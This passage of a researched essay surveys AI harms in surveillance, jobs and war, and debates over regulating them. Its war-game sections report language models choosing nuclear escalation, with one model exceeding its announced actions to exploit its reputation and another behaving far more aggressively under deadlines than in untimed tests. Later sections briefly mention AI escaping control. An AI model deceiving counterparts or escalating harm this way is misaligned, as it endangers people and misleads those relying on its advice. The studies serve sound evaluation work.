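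Low costs also help weapons spread. A group that can't train pilots or protect its radio links may still be able to buy drones that need neither. Better software helps such a group more than it helps an air force that could already hit its targets. There is almost no direct evidence on whether autonomous weapons make governments quicker to go to war. O'Connor says the Trump administration put unprecedented faith in automated systems when it attacked Iran, but the administration had many other reasons to attack, and most of the weapons were not autonomous.

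### Language models in war games

The Pentagon also wants AI to help its commanders decide what to do. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), its 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI cover AI agents for work such as intelligence, planning and targeting. Researchers can't watch language models advise a president in a real crisis, so they study them in simulated crises.

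*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which eight nations, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 turns. On each turn a nation could choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade agreements to a nuclear attack, and send messages to other nations. The researchers scored each action −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary business, 4 for posturing, 12 for nonviolent escalation such as a cyberattack, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios. The table shows results for the neutral scenario, in which no nation has attacked another at the start.

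| Model | Average escalation score | Violent actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |

GPT-3.5's score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 over the simulation, an increase of 156 percent (the paper says 256). In some runs, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no pattern the researchers could predict. The average score can be misleading because it adds up everything a nation does. Llama-2-Chat scored lower than GPT-4 mainly because it took about a third as many actions, but of the two, only Llama-2-Chat took violent actions.

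GPT-4 escalated less than GPT-3.5, but this probably has more to do with its training to follow instructions and avoid harm than with its greater capability. In GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without that training, 7 percent of actions were nuclear attacks. The comparison between the two versions is imperfect because GPT-4-Base could see less of the game's history.

### Three newer models in a nuclear crisis

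*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a harsher game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each led a nuclear superpower against a rival, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from its announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the affected side knew that this had happened.

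In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Each model led a side 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

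The last column is based on only three cases of all-out war. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Even so, someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it far more cautious than it was.

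No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side backed down only 25 percent of the time.

Payne's games were likely to produce escalation. Each began in a crisis and had a winner, and some prompts told a leader that the opportunity might not come again. A model playing to win had little reason to concede. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial.

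### Single questions and long crises

A much larger experiment seems to contradict Payne's. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts. It varied which country the model was advising and how the danger was described, and repeated every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. The rate of choosing either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

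GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. It almost never chose nuclear use when Jensen and colleagues asked it a single question, but it used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games. Part of the explanation is that a game contains many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions. If each decision had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, independently of the others, the chance of at least one use per game would be

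1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%

A model that looks safe when asked single questions could still start a nuclear war in nearly half of all long crises. The pressure in Payne's scenarios and each side's reactions to the other probably explain the difference between that rate and 95 percent.

The models' answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but another officer who asks the same question once may get it as the only answer.

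The country the models advised mattered more than the wording. Models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when they advised North Korea and about 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies. Language can matter too. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

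### Whether better models escalate less

The experiments don't show escalation steadily rising or falling as models improve. GPT-4 escalated less than GPT-3.5, but *Nuclear Deployed!* (2025), which ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models, found that stronger reasoning often increased the risk of catastrophic behavior. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt introduced coercion, though escalation in that game included economic pressure and harsh words. Consistent answers don't imply restraint either. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini answered questions about escalation most consistently and also chose nuclear use most often.

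The 0.2 percent of nuclear actions by GPT-3.5 and the 95 percent of Payne's games don't show that models have become more warlike, because the two figures measure different things. The first is a share of actions in a world that starts at peace. The second is a share of games, all of which start in a nuclear crisis. To find a trend, researchers would have to put each new generation of models through the same game.

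The way models escalate has changed more clearly. GPT-3.5 once justified a full nuclear attack as a way to remove a rival's nuclear threat and dominate the region. The models Payne tested built reputations and then exploited them. At low stakes, Claude matched its announced action 84 percent of the time. In the middle of the escalation scale, where the nuclear options begin, it went further than its announced action 70 percent of the time, and its opponents didn't adjust. Such a model might be a more useful adviser to a government than GPT-3.5, but it would also be more persuasive when it was wrong.

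People escalate in war games too. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both the models and the human participants chose harsher actions in the second round than in the first. Payne cites a 2024 study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they can't say whether 8 to 23 percent is high.

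Real military commands differ from all these games. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of the use of nuclear weapons. A leader can also reject a model's advice. The military would give a model its own instructions and classified documents, which could change the model's behavior in either direction. The simulations are therefore poor evidence of how likely nuclear war is, but they are better evidence that a model's advice can depend on a deadline, a country's name or chance, which a staff officer relying on that advice needs to know.

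### Pressure to field systems early

If the systems are this unreliable, it may seem odd that governments want them so soon. One reason is speed. A commander who expects the enemy to find and strike targets within minutes may feel unable to wait for a slower human process. Fear of a rival's lead has a similar effect. In simplified form, a state gains by fielding a system before it has finished testing it when

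r × L > T

where r is the chance of war during the testing period, L is the loss from fighting that war without the system, and T is the damage that testing would prevent. If L is 100 and T is 10, the state should wait unless it thinks war is more than 10 percent likely. A report that a rival is far ahead raises L, and so does a company's sales pitch, whether or not either is accurate. The state may also leave out of T the damage to foreign civilians, which makes early use look better still.

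Two rivals can pressure each other this way even if both would prefer to wait. An agreement could help, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Two governments that signed a treaty would therefore be unable to check how each other's models would behave in a crisis. Payne mentions another incentive to give up control. In experiments by other researchers, automated systems sometimes made nuclear threats more credible because they reduced human control.

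But this account doesn't fit the first uses very well. The United States used Maven in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in 2017 against Islamic State and al-Shabaab, which had no comparable AI, and Israel used Lavender against Hamas. Neither army was trying to catch up with its enemy's software. Both were already at war, so r was 1, and both had more surveillance data than people could go through.

Rivalry with China may explain why the Pentagon paid for Maven, but it doesn't explain the 20-second target checks in Gaza or the looser strike rules in Somalia, which were decisions about enemies who were far behind technologically. Paul Scharre describes the United States and China as competing to adopt AI, which also fits the evidence better than a race to build the most capable model.

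The Pentagon made Maven a formal, long-term program in March 2026, weeks into the war with Iran. By then, the Pentagon could cite thousands of strikes as proof that the system worked. Some other governments will want a similar system because of what Maven did in the first 24 hours of the war. They could also learn from the next nine months that hitting 13,000 targets in a month doesn't guarantee victory, which would give them a reason to finish testing before they use one.

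## Whether the three harms strengthen one another

Surveillance, automation and military use already contribute to one another in some cases. Israel's Lavender system flagged suspects partly from phone data, so it could not have listed 37,000 people without mass surveillance in Gaza. In China, unrest leads police to buy more face recognition, and those sales help pay for better software. Some researchers argue that several harms from AI together would be much worse than the sum of each alone.

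A hypothetical example shows how the three harms could strengthen one another. Suppose strikes, street protests and soldiers' refusal to shoot would each stop a government abuse half the time, independently of one another. The government would then get away with it 12.5 percent of the time. If automation made strikes useless and nothing else changed, that figure would rise to 25 percent. It would rise by the same amount if surveillance alone prevented protests, or if robots alone replaced the soldiers. These separate increases add up to 37.5 percentage points, but if all three changes happened together, the government would always get away with it, an increase of 87.5 points.

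The numbers are invented, and the result depends on which other checks remain. If free elections also stop an abuse half the time, losing the other checks raises the government's chance of succeeding to only 50 percent. Real checks also aren't independent. Soldiers are probably more likely to refuse when they face a large crowd, so surveillance that keeps crowds small would weaken two checks at once.

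### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity never recovers. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. In the *decisive* version, one abrupt event causes it, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. In the *accumulative* version, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it collapses after a shock that a healthier society might have survived. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission does little by itself.

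Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Fake videos and messages have destroyed trust in the news. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

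In this scenario, surveillance and job loss make society fragile, and war is one of the results. But a blackout across three continents would be a disaster even in a society with full employment and no surveillance, so the scenario doesn't show how much the earlier harms add to the damage.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites Covid-19, which spread from one region and disrupted the whole world economy. That example also counts against her, since the world economy recovered. She answers the objection that how harms accumulate is too complex to predict by saying that governments need to monitor the process for warning signs. Monitoring is reasonable, but nobody yet knows where the dangerous thresholds are.

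### The polycrisis model

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) breaks a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will interact to do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and the total damage will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Someone can accept that the harms interact without accepting that they will end in catastrophe.

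The case for interaction is that some harms make a society worse at dealing with others:

- Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which weakens the government.
- Responding to one crisis uses up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can buy protection from many harms, so those with the most power to act have less reason to.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

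Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately leaves out AI's benefits and most of the ways one harm could reduce another. For example, he notes that a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. We therefore can't use the model to determine whether interactions make things worse overall.

Some of the harms might even limit one another. A government weakened by riots and falling tax revenue would struggle to run a national surveillance system or a drone army. Bales allows for this, suggesting that AI could weaken some states and strengthen others, or that a weak state could fall to a coup whose leaders then build a strong one.

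### What social media research can show

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, October 2026) argued that safety tests miss harms that build up through repeated use. Every answer can pass when tested alone, even if months of such answers would leave someone isolated or dependent.

There is some good evidence that repetition matters. When social media users got approval for expressing moral outrage, they expressed more of it later. In a three-week study, repeated conversations with an overly agreeable chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with talking to other people. But a four-week randomized trial of chatbot use found no significant effect from the types of conversation it assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, which could mean that heavy use harmed them or that unhappy people used it more.

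Li and colleagues suggest that an agreeable chatbot could lead people to reveal more about themselves, which someone could then use to manipulate them. They say that no study has established this whole loop. Their case study covers individual chatbot users, so it provides no direct evidence on jobs or war. A comparable study of the three harms could follow the same towns for years, tracking job losses, protests and police purchases of surveillance software.

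### The argument from lost leverage

The most developed argument that the harms strengthen one another comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because these systems need human labor and thought.
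3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behavior, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Problems spread between systems. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against rules that would protect them.
6. If enough systems stop serving people, humanity loses control of its future, and people may not even be able to meet their basic needs.

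This can happen without any AI system seeking power, because firms replace workers to keep up with competitors and governments automate their armies to keep up with rivals. Governments have served citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A ruler who needs soldiers can't harm their families too much, and has to worry that they will refuse orders. Carlini points out that a model doesn't refuse in this way. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI might let a government predict unrest and shut it down before it becomes a threat.

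They also distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens. Rising incomes would therefore not disprove the argument, which makes it harder to test.

So far, employers' need for workers has hardly weakened. Workers' share of US output has stayed at about 60 percent for over a century, and AI has not caused widespread job losses. The argument is mainly a forecast about much more capable AI, and its historical premise is easier to test than that forecast.

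Governments' need for soldiers may have helped people gain political rights. Stokes-Avery's *Sacrifice, Citizenship, and Democratic Power* quotes Aristotle's observation that more people gained political rights as foot soldiers became more important. But the Soviet Union had a mass army and gave its soldiers no real vote, so a need for soldiers isn't enough to produce democracy. It also isn't always necessary to keep democracy, since the United States ended the draft in 1973 and remained a democracy.

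### What oil states suggest

A government with a lot of oil revenue needs less tax from its citizens, so oil states offer a partial test. Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) sums up the theory as "no taxation, no representation". Researchers have disagreed about whether the theory is true.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 and found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as their oil wealth grew. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the data and agreed about the period before the 1970s, but found a strong effect from about 1980. After that year, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 worth per person a year. With the cutoff at $500, the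 rate was five times as high for the countries below it.

Andersen and Ross think the change came from the nationalizations of the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept most of the profits, so rulers had less oil money to spend on staying in power.

A later study, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), followed 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 points on a 100-point scale, relative to the general trend among these countries. Government revenue fell and protests increased, as the theory predicts. The researchers are cautious about what caused the change. The countries also remained much less democratic than those without oil.

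This is fairly good evidence that oil money has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. It is much weaker evidence about whether a democracy would decay if its government no longer needed taxes from workers; Norway, for example, was a democracy when it found oil and still is one.

The analogy with AI is also imperfect because private companies, mostly American and Chinese, own the leading models. Most governments would have few AI companies to tax, and the rest might come to depend on theirs. The comparison with oil states may understate the danger, because their rulers still need soldiers and spend oil money to keep them loyal, while a ruler with an automated army might not need soldiers' loyalty.

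### When soldiers and officials refused

Soldiers who refused orders have sometimes decided who governs a country. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers who had fired on crowds mutinied the next day, and the tsar abdicated within a week. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

A soldier's refusal to obey may not prevent a massacre if the government can find others who will. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. Other officers led them, and the army killed at least several hundred people.

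In Petrograd and Moscow, the soldiers faced large crowds. If surveillance had let the government arrest the organizers beforehand, there might have been no crowd and no order to refuse. This is probably the best reason to think that surveillance and automated force would do more damage together than separately. Drone armies still need technicians and suppliers who could refuse to work, though there may be far fewer of them than soldiers. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post, suggests that governments may find it easier to ignore mass protests, but that individual hackers and saboteurs can still disrupt large systems.

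Officials can refuse too. In 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters put it in a safe and did nothing with it. Software that selected people for audits would have processed the list.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the harm automation can do when officials don't refuse to go along with it. The scheme spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and compared it with their welfare payments. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months, then lost their job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned $1,000 every two weeks all year. The system then demanded the benefits back. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that complaints would have overwhelmed a manual bureaucracy much sooner. Nobody can test that, and officials did have a chance to stop the scheme. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the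 method did not fit the law, but senior officials went ahead.

Robodebt's victims had very little economic leverage, since many were out of work. But in 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it later repaid the money. Courts and journalists can therefore protect people with little economic leverage, though in this case that took years.

### Income and votes without work

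Rich countries could share the gains from AI. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers get 60. AI raises output to 150 but cuts workers' pay to 30. The government could restore their income by taking 30 of the 120 units that now go to the owners of capital, leaving the owners with 90, up from 40 before AI.

Governments could afford this, but it would not happen automatically. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) finds that automation in Europe moves income from labor to capital, which governments tax more lightly. Output and tax revenue may both rise, but pressure on public budgets is unlikely to ease if people want more public services as the economy grows.

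The workers in the example would also get half their income from the government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such payments solve the economic problem by making a political one worse, because the government gains leverage over people who used to have leverage over it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use early, before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as oil states where most people live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have shared a lot of their oil wealth with citizens. Saudi Arabia is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for poverty, because its citizens can't vote their rulers out.

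People who depend on their government are in more danger if it also watches them closely. In the mathematical model in *A Dynamic Model of Authoritarian Social Control* (Lagunoff, 2024), an authoritarian government punishes poorer citizens more harshly than richer ones for the same observed behavior, and inequality grows over time. If real governments act this way, job losses would expose more people to harsh punishment, which would make them poorer still.

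People who lose their jobs can still vote. Retired people can't go on strike and rarely serve in the army, yet pensions are among the largest items of public spending in most rich democracies. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI agents, suggests that voters could redistribute income and ban AI from critical sectors. This is the strongest objection to the argument that people lose political power when their work is no longer needed, but it assumes that elections remain free. If a president loses an election and refuses to leave, soldiers and officials have to refuse the president's orders. Replacing them with AI could therefore endanger democracy more than replacing office workers would.

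Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that barely resists. He says the feedback loops they describe only make things worse, and that AI will spread differently under different political systems. The criticism isn't entirely fair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and expects citizens to resist surveillance. His examples of resistance are also mixed. The Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but the British government used soldiers to suppress them. American screenwriters won limits on AI through a strike in 2023, which worked because the studios still needed writers.

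AI could also strengthen citizens. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep pace with automated institutions. Someone who received a Robodebt notice today could ask a chatbot to find the averaging error and write an appeal in minutes. The agency could use AI to reject appeals just as quickly, but it would still have to obey a court that ruled against it, as long as the government respected its courts.

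## Whether rising harm is a reason to govern now

Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still want governments to regulate AI now. The argument needs only four premises:

1. AI already harms people through surveillance, job loss and war.
2. The harm will grow as AI improves.
3. Rules take years to make.
4. Some of the harm is hard to undo.

If all four are true, a government that waits until the harm is obviously serious will spend several more years writing rules while the harm keeps growing.

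People most often dispute the premise that harm grows as AI improves, but the argument for governing now only partly depends on it. If police arrest innocent people because they trust face matches too much, a rule that makes them check the matches is worth having this year, even if such arrests never become more common. Growth matters for rules that cost more than they currently save. A rule that would cost $1 million a year and prevent $800,000 of harm isn't worth having today. If the harm grows by 25 percent a year, the rule will break even in a year, but if it takes three years to pass, the government should have started two years ago to have it in place by then.

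Legislation often takes years. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI bills in the United States have largely stalled. Democrats take over Congress in January, but a Columbia professor told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Officials can change their own rules much faster. British police chiefs dropped their stricter threshold for face matches after a month.

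Harm can be hard to undo in two ways. Some of it is permanent for the victim, like the loss of Barakat's arm, whereas Robodebt's victims got their money back. A harmful practice can also become hard to end, for example because police have built their investigations around it. This second problem is the better reason to govern soon, because a practice that becomes entrenched during a year's delay will go on causing harm after that year.

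### Which premises each view disputes

| View | What it disputes | Rules it supports now |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rises with capability (Carlini, Amodei) | Nothing, though Amodei said in January that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet | Rules for early harms that governments could later extend to worse ones |
| Adoption and institutions set the pace (Narayanan and Kapoor) | That harm grows as AI improves, since they expect it to grow as AI spreads | Separate rules for each sector, and measures that help society absorb harm |
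| Power and use (Sania and colleagues) | That harm has to wait for better AI | Limits on agencies that already have the systems |
| Accuracy in war (Arkin) | That harm grows as AI improves | A moratorium on armed robots while researchers find out whether they save civilians |
| Prosperity (Andreessen) | That AI does lasting harm to workers | None on these grounds |
| Discontinuity (Yudkowsky and Soares) | That today's harms are a guide to the worst one | Rules that stop anyone from building superintelligence |

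Most of these people want some rules now, but for different reasons. Sania and colleagues' argument requires only that AI already does harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that legislation is less urgent in sectors where AI spreads slowly, such as hospitals, than in covert surveillance.

Optimism like Arkin's gives a government a reason to wait before regulating. If better software will soon prevent most false matches, a strict rule about them may be obsolete by the time it passes. But this holds only if police don't search far more often, and greater accuracy doesn't protect a protester whom the software correctly identifies.

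### The Collingridge dilemma

A technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows its effects, a problem called the *Collingridge dilemma* after the British scholar David Collingridge. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, suggest that the dilemma is nowhere more apparent than in AI, because people can't forecast the risks until AI is in wide use, and by then it is difficult to regulate. They also describe a "pacing problem", in which laws take years to pass while the technology keeps changing.

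An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose acting now costs 2. Waiting costs nothing if harm doesn't grow, and 10 if it does. If p is the chance that harm will grow, waiting costs 10p on average, so acting now is better when

10p > 2

which means when p is above 20 percent. Now suppose late action works fairly well, so that waiting costs only 3 if harm grows. Acting now is then better only if p is above 67 percent. Two people who both think harm has a 40 percent chance of growing could therefore disagree about whether to act, because one of them thinks the problem will be easy to fix later.

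The example assumes that AI does no harm yet and that an early rule works perfectly. Changing either assumption moves the answer.

| Assumptions | Act now if the chance of growth is above |
|---|---|
| Original example | 20% |
| Late action works fairly well, so waiting costs at most 3 | 67% |
| AI already does harm, so waiting costs 1 even without growth | 11% |
| The early rule prevents only half the loss | 40% |

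If the loss from waiting were more than 2 even without growth, acting now would be better whatever the chance of growth. That is roughly Sania and colleagues' position. The last row matters to people who worry that legislators will regulate the wrong thing.

Ojanen and colleagues have some evidence on how to make early rules last. In mid-2024 they surveyed a panel of 29 European officials, researchers and others who work on AI policy. The panel broadly agreed that whether rules remain useful depends more on how well authorities enforce them than on their scope or technical details. If the panel is right, legislators don't have to predict AI's effects very accurately, as long as they fund a competent regulator. But the panel was small, and at most three of its members came from industry.

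### Amodei's case for binding rules

The Collingridge dilemma is also part of Amodei's explanation for why Anthropic used to ask only for transparency laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, Amodei (2026) writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon, but much less clear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. The laws Anthropic supported would have required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Legislators could later use that evidence to write more precise rules.

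He had seen in Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy how early rules can go wrong. A company that commits to a fixed list of requirements for future models, he writes, will probably spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on requirements that matter very little. It will also find that the list left out some of the biggest risks. Such mistakes are harder to correct in a law than in a company's policy.

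By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough for binding rules. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattacks convinced him that AI could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He wants governments to regulate the most capable models the way they regulate airplanes. Independent testers would examine each model, and the government could block or reverse its release if it was too dangerous.

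The invented numbers can show why someone might reasonably change their mind like this. Suppose a transparency law costs 0.5 and reduces the loss from growing harm from 10 to 6, because regulators know more when they later act. Then doing nothing is best if the chance that harm grows is below 12.5 percent, transparency is best between 12.5 and 25 percent, and a binding rule is best above that. Someone whose estimate rose from 20 to 30 percent should switch from transparency to a binding rule, and each choice would have been right given their estimate at the time.

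But the mandatory tests would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A model could pass them all and still help a government read its citizens' messages or help an army choose targets. The draft bill that Anthropic has shown members of Congress is narrower still, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

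Amodei proposes separate measures for surveillance, weapons and jobs. He would stop government agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk and analyzing it, and he would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. He would also give anyone facing legal action by the government a right to AI as capable as the government's. To slow job losses, he suggests better statistics, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost income when people have to take a lower-paid job. He thinks a large share of workers will need long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor.

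In September, Amodei went further and called for slower improvement of AI models, so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, he wrote that the size of the risks depends heavily on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). According to Stanton, Amodei also proposed a waiting period before developers may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days before doing this.

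### Anthropic's commercial interest

Amodei runs Anthropic, which could benefit if these rules are strict. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) argues that mandatory tests would cost Anthropic little extra, because it already pays for extensive safety testing, but would burden startups, universities and open-source developers.

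The proposed thresholds weaken the objection about small developers. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the June essay covers only developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. That leaves out universities and nearly all startups, though the rules could still favor Anthropic over large rivals that test less.

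Government power over models can also hurt the company that asks for it. Two days after Amodei published the June essay, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two of its models. Anthropic couldn't easily separate foreign users from the rest, so it disabled both models for everyone.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning the race. Amodei also says nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. Karpf and Amodei disagree less about whether governments should act than about how much influence Amodei should have over what governments do.

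*Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that shares of Anthropic, now a public company, rose sharply on the day of the November essay. That doesn't show that investors expected to profit from the rules. Anthropic's interests are a good reason to look for independent evidence of the risks and to let others write the details, but they don't make the proposals wrong. The CEO's proposals on surveillance are harder to explain as a sales strategy, although a law against bulk analysis of Americans' data would also help Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

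### Adapting to AI

Testing and blocking models reduces harm by controlling what AI can do or who can get it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, expect this to get harder as training gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government trying to control every model above a fixed level of capability would have to supervise more and more developers, and eventually perhaps individuals.

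Bernardi and colleagues therefore want more *adaptation*, which means reducing the harm that a given capability does once a given number of people have it. They compare this to building flood defenses as well as cutting carbon emissions. Adaptation can work through *avoidance*, which makes a harmful use harder or riskier to attempt; *defense*, which makes the use less likely to hurt anyone; and *remedy*, which limits the damage afterward. Their examples are election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control, but the scheme also fits surveillance, work and war.

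| | Avoidance | Defense | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Allow searches only for serious crimes | Require other evidence before an arrest | Free and compensate people quickly after a mistake |
| Automation | Give employers tax incentives to keep staff | Help workers learn new skills before they lose their jobs | Pay wage insurance |
| AI targeting | Limit whom an army may attack | Require enough time to check each target | Investigate strikes and treat and compensate survivors |

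Avoidance, defense and remedy roughly match the three factors that determine total harm: the number of uses, the share of uses that injure someone, and the severity of each injury. If each measure cut its factor by 30 percent, total harm would fall to 0.7³, or about 34 percent, of its original level. The number of uses would then have to rise almost threefold to return harm to that level. Three modest measures can therefore offset a lot of growth in use, even if nobody controls the models.

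Kapoor and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they think society needs other defenses besides making models safe and keeping them from dangerous people. They call *resilience*, a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, the most neglected part of managing AI's risks.

Although a state has good reason to help hospitals survive a cyberattack, it has little reason to help citizens avoid its own surveillance. Resilience against governments therefore depends on courts, journalists and auditors whom the government can't easily silence.

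### Narrow rules and stronger oversight

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI giving his own views, argued that oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens all need access to strong AI. An AI system could search far more government records for wrongdoing than a human inspector could. Its operators could also erase its memory afterward, so a government might show it more secret material than it would show a person. Someone would still have to decide what the system looks for and act on what it finds, and a government that wanted to avoid scrutiny could interfere with both.

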